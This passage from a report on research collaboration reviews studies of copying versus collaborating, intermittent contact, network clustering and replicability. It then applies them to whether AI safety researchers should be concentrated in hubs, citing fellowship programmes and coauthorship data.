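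A group can do worse when all its members copy the single best solution. In simulations reported in *Better than Best*, groups whose members picked at random among the solutions that beat their own could outperform groups whose members always took the best one. A group of chemists might benefit similarly if some of them adopted the second-best technique in the building and improved it.

*Copy or collaborate?* (Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson, 2025) uses a simulation to distinguish copying from collaborating. When people copy, they adopt their most successful contact's solution. When they collaborate, they keep their own solution and ask their contacts what step they would take next from there. A contact with a different skill may see an improvement that the person asking would have missed.

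The simulated groups had 16 members searching a landscape of possible solutions with many hills. Groups connected in a line did better than fully connected groups when members only copied each other, but full connection was better when they only collaborated. Compared with 16 people who never communicated, copying raised the group's average but made the best solution anyone found worse, while collaboration improved the best solution. Fully connected groups could get both benefits by collaborating first and copying later.

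This explanation helps us think about an office. A researcher who explains her own problem to a colleague over lunch may return with a better version of her idea, while one who hears which project is going well may switch to it. Counting conversations wouldn't distinguish between the two. But the explanation doesn't fit Mason and Watts's experiment very well, because their players saw only where others had drilled, and efficient networks still did better.

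The benefit of collaboration in this model also depends on members having different skills. Akçakır and colleagues drew the 16 members' skills at random from a pool of 100. If everyone had the same skill, members would suggest only steps that the others could already see. Since people in shared spaces tend to talk to others like themselves, a real group may get less from collaboration than the simulated one.

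### Contact with breaks

Most of this work varies who can communicate with whom, but *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence* (Bernstein, Shore and Lazer, 2018) varied when people could communicate. Groups of three worked on the travelling salesperson problem, which means finding the shortest route that visits every city on a map and returns to the start. Each person worked on the same map over a series of rounds. Random assignment decided whether they saw the other two members' routes after every round, only after some rounds, or never.

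Groups in constant contact had good average routes because members with poor routes could learn from the others. But they found the shortest possible route less often than groups without contact, because they tried fewer different routes. Groups without contact had a worse average. Groups with intermittent contact found the shortest route about as often as groups without contact, and their average was close to that of groups in constant contact.

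| Contact | Average solution | Chance of finding the best solution |
|---|---|---|
| After every round | High | Lower |
| After some rounds | High | High |
| Never | Lower | High |

Whether a group's best result or its average matters more depends on the work. If three chemists are looking for a new catalyst, one success is enough, because the other two can use it. The average matters more for three surgeons who each treat their own patients. Research is usually more like the chemists' search, but group members need enough contact to recognise and build on each other's successes.

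Routes improved most in the rounds when people saw each other's work after a period apart, because by then they had different routes to compare, whereas people in constant contact often saw a slight variation on their own. Bernstein and colleagues also found that letting people save and reload their best route had much the same effect as constant contact, improving the average route but reducing exploration. A researcher can therefore converge too early on her own previous work even when she works alone.

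This experiment is the best evidence that breaks can help, because the assignment was random and the participants were people rather than simulated agents. But anyone can calculate the length of a route immediately, while a research group often can't tell which of two ideas is better until months after its members compare them. Three strangers solving a puzzle also don't have reputations or grants that depend on the answer. Nor does the experiment show how long a break should last, since a few rounds of a puzzle might correspond to a week of research or to a year.

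### Broadway musicals and drug research

Uzzi and Spiro (2005), in *Collaboration and Creativity*, looked for a middle range of connection in a real industry. They studied the people who created Broadway musicals from 1945 to 1989, such as composers, lyricists and directors, and linked any two who had worked on the same show. They then measured how far the whole industry resembled a "small world", in which people form tight clusters but only a few steps separate any two of them. The measure is

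$$Q = \frac{\text{clustering} / \text{clustering expected by chance}}{\text{path length} / \text{path length expected by chance}}$$

Clustering is high when a composer's past collaborators have also worked with each other. Path length is the average number of steps between two people.

Musicals did better commercially and with critics as Q rose to a certain point, then did worse as it rose further. Uzzi and Spiro's explanation is that in a loosely connected industry, good material rarely reaches people who could use it, and teams have little reason to trust newcomers. In a very tightly connected one, everybody has worked together and knows the same material.

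Q has one value a year for the whole industry, so 45 years provide at most 45 different values. Television, production costs and audiences' tastes also changed over that period. Uzzi and Spiro controlled for several such influences, but a curve based on so few years is weak evidence for an ideal level of connection, and a laboratory couldn't use Broadway's best value of Q to decide how many people to put in one building. Success on Broadway also differs from success in science, because a musical only has to please its audience, while a popular scientific claim can still be false.

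Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019) tested scientific claims more directly in *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*. They collected 51,292 published claims about how a drug or other chemical affects a gene, and compared them with the results of a large programme of automated experiments. Claims that appeared in one paper agreed with the experiments 19% more often than chance would predict. Claims that appeared in several papers agreed about 45% more often than chance, so independent confirmation seems informative.

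Among 2,493 claims with at least two published findings, those whose supporting papers shared authors and used similar methods were less likely to hold up than those supported by separate teams with more varied methods. Two papers from overlapping teams may repeat the same mistake, such as using a contaminated cell line or analysing the data in a faulty way.

The study is observational, and centralised communities may work on different kinds of claim, including ones that are harder to replicate. The automated experiments can also fail to match a correct finding if they used different cells or doses. Danchev and colleagues measured shared authorship and methods rather than distance, so their results don't show that researchers in one building produce less reliable work. But researchers who work near each other write more papers together and read more of the same literature, and both can make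 a community more centralised.

### When convergence is costly

Whether convergence helps or harms research depends mostly on how hard the problem is. If one method is clearly better, almost everyone will discover this whatever their colleagues think, and quick agreement saves time. Zollman's 2025 review reports that, in both models and experiments, diverse approaches consistently help on hard problems, where the best options look alike or a good solution lies far from the obvious ones. Even then, *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* points out that the arrangements that maintain diversity can also stop a community from agreeing quickly on a theory that works.

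Slow feedback makes early agreement harder to correct. A software team that picks the wrong design may find out within a week. If each test takes three years, a field may choose its direction on two or three results, and a researcher who returns to an abandoned approach risks much of her career. But isolated researchers need many more rounds of testing to agree, and when tests are this slow, that means waiting decades for an answer. Such fields would do better to share results freely and pay some people to continue with approaches that look second best.

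Convergence also does more harm when there are few independent groups. Suppose five groups each have a 30% chance of missing a serious flaw in a popular result. If their chances are independent, all five miss it about once in 400 cases (0.3⁵). If they all use the same method and the misses come from that method, all five miss it 30% of the time. Someone who treated their agreement as five independent checks would then be far too confident.

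People can lose this independence just by watching each other's decisions. Zollman's review gives a standard example in which people take turns drawing three marbles from a bag and announcing whether they think it contains more red or more blue. If the first three people all say "red", the fourth says "red" too, even if she draws two blue marbles and one red. But the third person would have said "red" whatever he drew, so she learned very little from his announcement. Everyone after her reasons the same way, so a long line of agreement may depend on only the first two draws.

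Groups in laboratory versions of this game tend to waste information, as the theory predicts. They do better when someone ignores the earlier announcements and relies on her own marbles, because the people after her then learn something new. Researchers could get the same benefit by writing down which projects they think are promising, and why, before they hear what others have chosen.

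## What the findings imply for placing AI safety researchers

No study appears to have measured whether AI safety researchers collaborate more, or do better research, when they work near each other. Training programmes have surveyed their alumni, and analysts have mapped who writes papers with whom, but none compared researchers who share an office with similar researchers who don't. Any advice on where these researchers should work is therefore an inference from studies of other groups, such as scientists at Jussieu and software engineers at an online retailer.

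### Where AI safety researchers work

Nobody seems to have published a count of AI safety researchers by city. A forum post, *There should be more AI safety hubs*, names San Francisco, Berkeley, London, Oxford and Washington, D.C. as the places where most of them work, followed by Boston, Toronto, New York, Singapore and Cambridge. The list is one writer's impression, and the post gives no numbers.

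Estimates of the field's total size are better. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that about 600 full-time-equivalent staff worked on technical AI safety in 2025, and about 500 on policy, advocacy and similar tasks. The count covers only organisations that its author could find, and one commenter objected that many academics do such research without calling it AI safety. The headcounts are also rough, and one organisation appears in the technical list twice, with 10 staff in one entry and 40 in the other.

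The list doesn't record where people work, but it does show that more than half of the active technical organisations have five or fewer staff. Many of them could share one building, and someone in a five-person group has few colleagues in their own organisation to ask for help.

The field looks more dispersed when it is defined more broadly. *AI safety*, a page of publication data from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), covers English-language articles from 2019 to 2024. At least 21% had an author at an American organisation, 12% at a Chinese one and 5% at a German one. The American total of 11,829 implies roughly 56,000 articles worldwide, far more than 600 people could have written. Most of their authors probably don't belong to the community that rents offices in Berkeley and London. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports that American institutions also dominate the list of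 those that publish most, although Tsinghua University comes fifth.

Training programmes reinforce the concentration in a few cities. MATS is a fellowship that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors. In 2026 it offered places in Berkeley, London or remotely, depending on the mentor's preference (*Apply to MATS Summer 2026*). Fellows therefore tend to go where mentors already are.

### The case for and against concentration

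*There should be more AI safety hubs* argues that geographic concentration deprives the field of experienced recruits who can't easily move. It also raises a concern about groupthink and says that the British and Californian communities both benefit from having different priorities.

The same post gives reasons for caution about new hubs. Few people can run a hub well, and those who can have other valuable things to do. A city needs researchers to justify an office, but may struggle to attract them without one. New hubs could also do harm if they draw researchers away from places where they would have gained more from the people around them.

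Visa rules limit how many researchers can work in one place, whatever the benefits of bringing them together. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* describes a four-month extension in which 45% of 36 scholars joined a London office, 11% joined one in Berkeley, and the rest worked remotely. Visitors could get permission to do independent research for up to six months in Britain, but typically only three in the United States. Remote scholars mainly cited visas and personal reasons, and some who already lived in the United States preferred to stay where they were rather than work in Berkeley.

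Other programmes try to reach people who can't move. AI Safety Camp, whose participants work on research projects in teams, says in *Funding case AI Safety Camp* that part of its purpose is to support new researchers outside the Bay Area and London. The Cooperative AI Foundation funded a fellowship in Cape Town, which it describes in *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* as an investment in a young AI safety community in Africa.

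Nobody has reliably quantified the trade-offs in these arguments. MATS directs tens of millions of dollars a year towards AI safety research, but admits in a job advertisement, *Impact Analyst* (2026), that its understanding of its own impact is "still more qualitative than it should be".

### A community that formed online

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) trace how effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety brought several communities together. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and an existential risk is one that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.) They call the result an epistemic culture, meaning a community's shared ways of producing and judging knowledge.

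They identify four ways in which the field develops and passes on its ideas: career advice and web forums, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. People can take part in all four without sharing a building, which suggests that opening offices in several cities is less likely to be enough to keep ideas diverse. A researcher in Cape Town may read the same forum posts as one in Berkeley and seek money from the same funder.

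The analysis describes a culture and doesn't measure how similar its members' beliefs are. It also appeared in a critical context, a journal issue on AI and power. *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) reports the issue editors' argument that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what researchers can say in computer science papers. A later commentary, *Contesting AI Safety* (Tech Policy Press), goes further and credits this culture with driving much of today's research and policymaking.

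Asking members of such a community separately is one way to find out what each of them thinks. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interviewer asked safety researchers what they expected to happen and what mistakes the field had made, and told them to answer from their own understanding of the world as far as possible rather than defer to others. A hub could question its members this way before they discuss which projects to start, though nobody has tested this in an AI safety office.

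### The divide between safety and ethics research

AI ethics researchers study present harms such as discrimination by automated systems, while AI safety researchers concentrate more on controlling highly capable systems and preventing catastrophes. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often the two groups co-write papers. They used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They then labelled authors by the keywords in their papers and mapped the collaborations of the 4,564 people with at least two.

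They found that 83.1% of collaborations were within one group. Of the collaborations that involved a safety researcher, 73.5% were with another safety researcher, and the equivalent figure for ethics was 68.2%. These percentages fit together if, for every tie between the groups, there are 2.77 ties within safety and 2.14 within ethics:

$$\frac{2.77 + 2.14}{2.77 + 2.14 + 1} = 83.1\%$$

With groups of these proportions, random mixing would put about 49% of ties across the divide, instead of the observed 17%.

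The true separation is probably smaller. The keyword method classified 51% of the authors in the network as neither purely safety nor purely ethics researchers. The calculation above allows for only two categories, so Roytburg and Miller seem to have excluded mixed authors from the 83.1% or assigned each of them to a side.

The labels also depend on the collaborations. Writing a safety paper together makes both people more likely to count as safety authors, so their labels would tend to match even if they had chosen each other at random. Roytburg and Miller checked their results by shuffling labels among authors, but shuffling removes this effect, so the check can't show how much of the 83.1% this effect accounts for.

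They also warn that contact between the groups depends on very few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. But the figure was still 52.9% after shuffling, so most of this concentration would exist however the researchers were divided into two groups. Their finding on distance is more specific to the safety–ethics divide, with 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% in the shuffled networks.

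In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) separated safety papers from ethics papers differently. To test whether AI safety research addresses harm to Black people, they used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences. Their classifications matched 81% of Roytburg and Miller's ethics labels but only 27% of the safety labels. Reclassifying most of one field's papers would change any measure of the distance between the two fields.

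Silva and Oduro nevertheless found a large difference in subject matter. Only 11% of safety papers mentioned direct harms to society, compared with 78% of ethics papers, and just 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race. They argue that safety researchers define safety in a way that treats harm to Black people as a lesser problem of bias. Roytburg and Miller, by contrast, think the obstacles are more social and institutional than intellectual, and recommend joint conference tracks and workshops.

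This disagreement matters for deciding where to place researchers. Putting the groups in one building could help if they mainly lack occasions to meet. But if they disagree about which harms matter, they could work near each other for years and still have little reason to write a paper together. Neither study recorded where authors worked, so neither can settle the disagreement.

### Which general findings are likely to transfer

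AI safety research needs little equipment that people must share in person. In Silva and Oduro's data, 94% of safety papers relied on automated metrics, which a researcher with enough computing power can usually run from anywhere. The earlier findings on economists and software engineers are therefore more relevant than studies of wet laboratories, but they differ. Elite economics departments had stopped raising their members' output by the 1990s, while software engineers still lost useful feedback when they worked apart from their teammates. Most likely, established theorists gain little from nearby colleagues, and people learning to run experiments gain more.

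Researchers who read each other online already know roughly who works on what, so a hub should lead to fewer new collaborations than it otherwise would, but probably still some. Sharing a room at the Harvard imaging event seemed to produce extra joint applications even though everyone there could look each other up. A forum profile also doesn't show whether two people would enjoy working together.

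Results in AI safety are often hard to check. A benchmark score is available within hours, but it may not predict whether a method would control a far more capable system that nobody has built. If the models of scientific communities apply, early agreement within a hub is therefore likely to do more harm in AI safety than in a field where a failed experiment quickly exposes the mistake. A funder can pay some people to continue with less popular approaches whether or not they work in a hub.

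Many people in the field also expect AI systems to become far more powerful within a few years. Joint papers at Jussieu took two years to increase, which is 40% of the time left for someone who expects to have only five. The delay might be shorter in machine learning, where researchers publish faster than in many laboratory sciences. But feedback can start on the first day, as it did for new software engineers. People who expect to have little time therefore have more reason to use existing offices and seat newcomers beside their mentors than to build a new hub whose benefits depend on future collaborations.

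### An illustrative calculation for thirty groups

Suppose that 30 AI safety groups move into one building. They form

$$\frac{30 \times 29}{2} = 435$$

pairs. At Jussieu, sharing a building raised the annual chance that two laboratories published together by 1.46 percentage points. Applied to 435 pairs, that is 6.35, or about six extra pairs publishing together each year. The calculation is only illustrative, because it assumes that AI safety groups would respond as those laboratories did. The table varies that assumption.

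| Assumption | Gain per pair, in points | Extra pairs per year |
|---|---|---|
| Main Jussieu estimate | 1.46 | 6 |
| Lower end of its confidence interval | 0.4 | 2 |
| Upper end of its confidence interval | 2.5 | 11 |
| Estimate for laboratories with similar keywords | 0.6 | 3 |
| Groups half the size of the laboratories | 0.37 | 2 |
| Everyone on one floor, with twice the effect | 2.9 | 13 |

The row on group size assumes that Jussieu's laboratories had ten researchers each and the AI safety groups have five. Between two laboratories of ten, there are 100 pairs of people, one from each, who might start a project together. Between two groups of five, there are 25. Most AI safety organisations are small, so this is a strong reason to think that six is too high.

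The figure is also too high if the groups already know each other well, or if the building is so large that many of them sit too far apart for the Allen curve to predict much extra contact. New projects with neighbours may also replace projects with people elsewhere, as they seem to have done at Jussieu, so six extra pairs inside the building could mean fewer than six extra pairs across the field.

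Other differences could make the estimate of six pairs too low. Jussieu's laboratories were already within a few minutes' walk of each other before the moves, whereas a hub might bring together groups from different continents. Pairs of AI safety groups may also be more likely to write joint papers than pairs at Jussieu, where 0.4% did so in an average year. If proximity multiplies the usual rate instead of adding a fixed number of percentage points, a usual rate of 2% would rise by 7 points, or about 30 pairs. The calculation also leaves out benefits other than joint papers, such as training newcomers.

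The same six pairs might publish together every year, or the pairs might change, so five years could bring anywhere from about six partnerships to about 32. The estimate of 1.46 points is an average that includes the first two years after a move, when joint papers hadn't yet increased, so a hub that closed after two years might produce almost no extra joint papers.

### Results from in-person and remote programmes

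In *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, 63% of alumni surveyed in 2024 said they had met a research collaborator through the programme. When MATS asked 123 alumni in 2025 how it had helped them, the most common answers were better skills (32 people), a stronger résumé (30) and professional connections (24). Alumni who did well were probably more willing to reply, and these figures don't separate the effect of being in the same place from the effects of mentors and money.

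In the 2024 extension, about as many scholars worked remotely as in London, which offered a chance to compare the two groups. Around 75% of scholars published their results in some form, but the retrospective doesn't break this down by group. Even if it did, each group had only about 16 people, so a gap of less than roughly 30 percentage points could easily be chance. Visas and personal preference also decided who went where, so the groups may have differed from the start.

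PIBBSS is a summer fellowship for researchers from fields such as neuroscience and law. In 2023 its 18 fellows worked remotely for the first half of the three-month programme and then shared an office in Prague for six weeks, with a retreat of four or five days at each end. The organisers, Nora and Dusan, believe the time together significantly helped the fellows' research and motivation. One fellow counted about ten actual or potential collaborators from the programme.

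They were also happier with the fellows' output than in 2022, before the programme had a residency for everyone. But in 2023 they also introduced progress reports and a closing symposium, and the fellows averaged about three more years of research experience. Any of these could explain the improvement.

Remote programmes have produced researchers too. *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* traced the careers of 101 people from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps, and the evaluators judged which of them would have succeeded without the camp. Holton notes in the comments that these camps were virtual. *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* gives the organisers' preliminary estimate of $12,000 to $30,000 per new AI safety researcher. The estimate depends heavily on the evaluators' judgement, but it is evidence that people can enter the field without moving to a hub.

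SPAR, a part-time remote mentoring programme, offered more than 130 projects in early 2026, according to *SPAR Spring 2026*. *Register for SPAR Demo Day on Saturday, Dec 13* (Topaz, rebecca_baron and Covarrubias, 2025) reports that earlier projects reached leading machine learning conferences and led to job offers. It doesn't give the share of projects that did so, which a funder would need to compare SPAR with other programmes.

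*Widening AI Safety's talent pipeline*, by Gardner-Challis and Castaing, describes an Australian course in which 21 people met in person in Sydney or Melbourne every Saturday for 14 weeks in 2025, while a teaching assistant helped remotely. Nineteen finished. Participants guessed that they would have had a 42% chance of completing the full curriculum alone, but the course covered only part of it, and a refundable deposit gave them another reason to stay. The course cost about A$900 per person, with free venues and some unpaid organisers.

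Job outcomes look similar across programmes. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay estimates that about 80% of 647 alumni from nine fellowships still work in AI safety. MATS reports the same figure for its own alumni. Clay included only people who listed a fellowship on LinkedIn and judged quickly who counted as working in the field. The programmes also select people who already want these jobs, so the 80% figure is weak evidence about the effect of a fellowship, and even weaker evidence about the effect of its location.

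### Five ways to place researchers

The last column below rates how well the evidence supports an inference to AI safety. It doesn't rate the original studies.

| Arrangement | General finding in its favour | Main cost | Strength of the inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large hub | Laboratories that came to share a building wrote more joint papers | Relocation, visas and more similar ideas | Moderate for joint papers, weak for better research |
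| Several smaller hubs | Slower sharing sometimes preserved better options in models and experiments | Fewer potential partners in each place, and more organisers | Weak |
| Residencies and retreats | Short meetings increased joint grant applications | Travel, and time away from home and current work | Moderate for introductions, weak for finished research |
| Remote mentoring with visits | Cheaper flights increased collaboration between distant chemists | Less everyday feedback for newcomers | Moderate for keeping projects going, weak for training |
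| Seats among other fields | Dissimilar laboratories seemed to gain most from sharing a building | Fewer AI safety colleagues nearby | Weak, with conflicting results |

A large hub makes most sense for training. Students and new engineers gained more from experienced colleagues than established researchers did, so a hub filled with independent senior people would probably waste much of its advantage. Members also have to show up to benefit. Of the MATS scholars who signed up for the London office, 58% worked there regularly and 17% spent little or no time there, so a funder that pays for 100 desks may bring far fewer than 100 people into regular contact.

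Splitting the 30 groups into three hubs of ten would leave 45 pairs in each building, or 135 in total. At the Jussieu rate, that gives about two extra collaborating pairs a year instead of six. The difference would be smaller if researchers have time for only one or two new partners, since a hub of ten groups might provide enough. The best reason for smaller hubs is that they include people who can't or won't move. The argument that they also protect independent thinking is weaker, because members of different hubs read the same forums and may depend on the same funders.

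Residencies and retreats suit people who could work together but have never met. A group that already meets weekly is unlikely to gain many new contacts from a retreat. PIBBSS employed the equivalent of one and a half full-time organisers for 18 fellows, so even temporary gatherings can take a lot of staff time. The puzzle experiment on intermittent contact offers some support for meeting, separating and meeting again. A funder could test what a residency adds by randomly assigning accepted fellows to an early or a late one, then comparing the two groups' projects before the late one begins.

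Remote mentoring lets a person in Sydney work with a suitable mentor in Berkeley instead of a less suitable one nearby. The better match could easily outweigh the loss from distance, especially for someone with research experience. Camp participants interviewed for *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp* tended to think they would prefer the remote format, although they hadn't tried both. Evidence from software engineers suggests that beginners would miss out on small corrections from someone at the next desk. A visit at the start could establish the relationship, but a few days can't replace months of such corrections. The Australian course put learners near each other and kept the expert remote, whereas the findings on training favour being near the expert. The course was probably still better than none for people who couldn't leave their jobs.

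Placing safety researchers in a university department or another shared office could expose them to methods their own community overlooks. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that people worried about existential risk may have given up some of academia's strengths along with its faults by building their own institutions. Roytburg and Miller suggest, for example, that tools safety researchers developed for examining the inside of a model could help ethics researchers audit it for bias. Because those two groups have a technical subject in common, they are better candidates for neighbouring desks than two groups chosen only because they differ.

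The evidence on mixing dissimilar researchers conflicts, since dissimilar pairs seemed to gain more from proximity at Jussieu and similar pairs seemed to gain more at MIT and Harvard. One cautious arrangement would seat three or four safety researchers together inside a machine learning department. They could still check each other's work, and each would be within 20 metres of people who don't share their assumptions. This suggestion is an inference from studies of offices and laboratories, and nobody has tested it with AI safety researchers.
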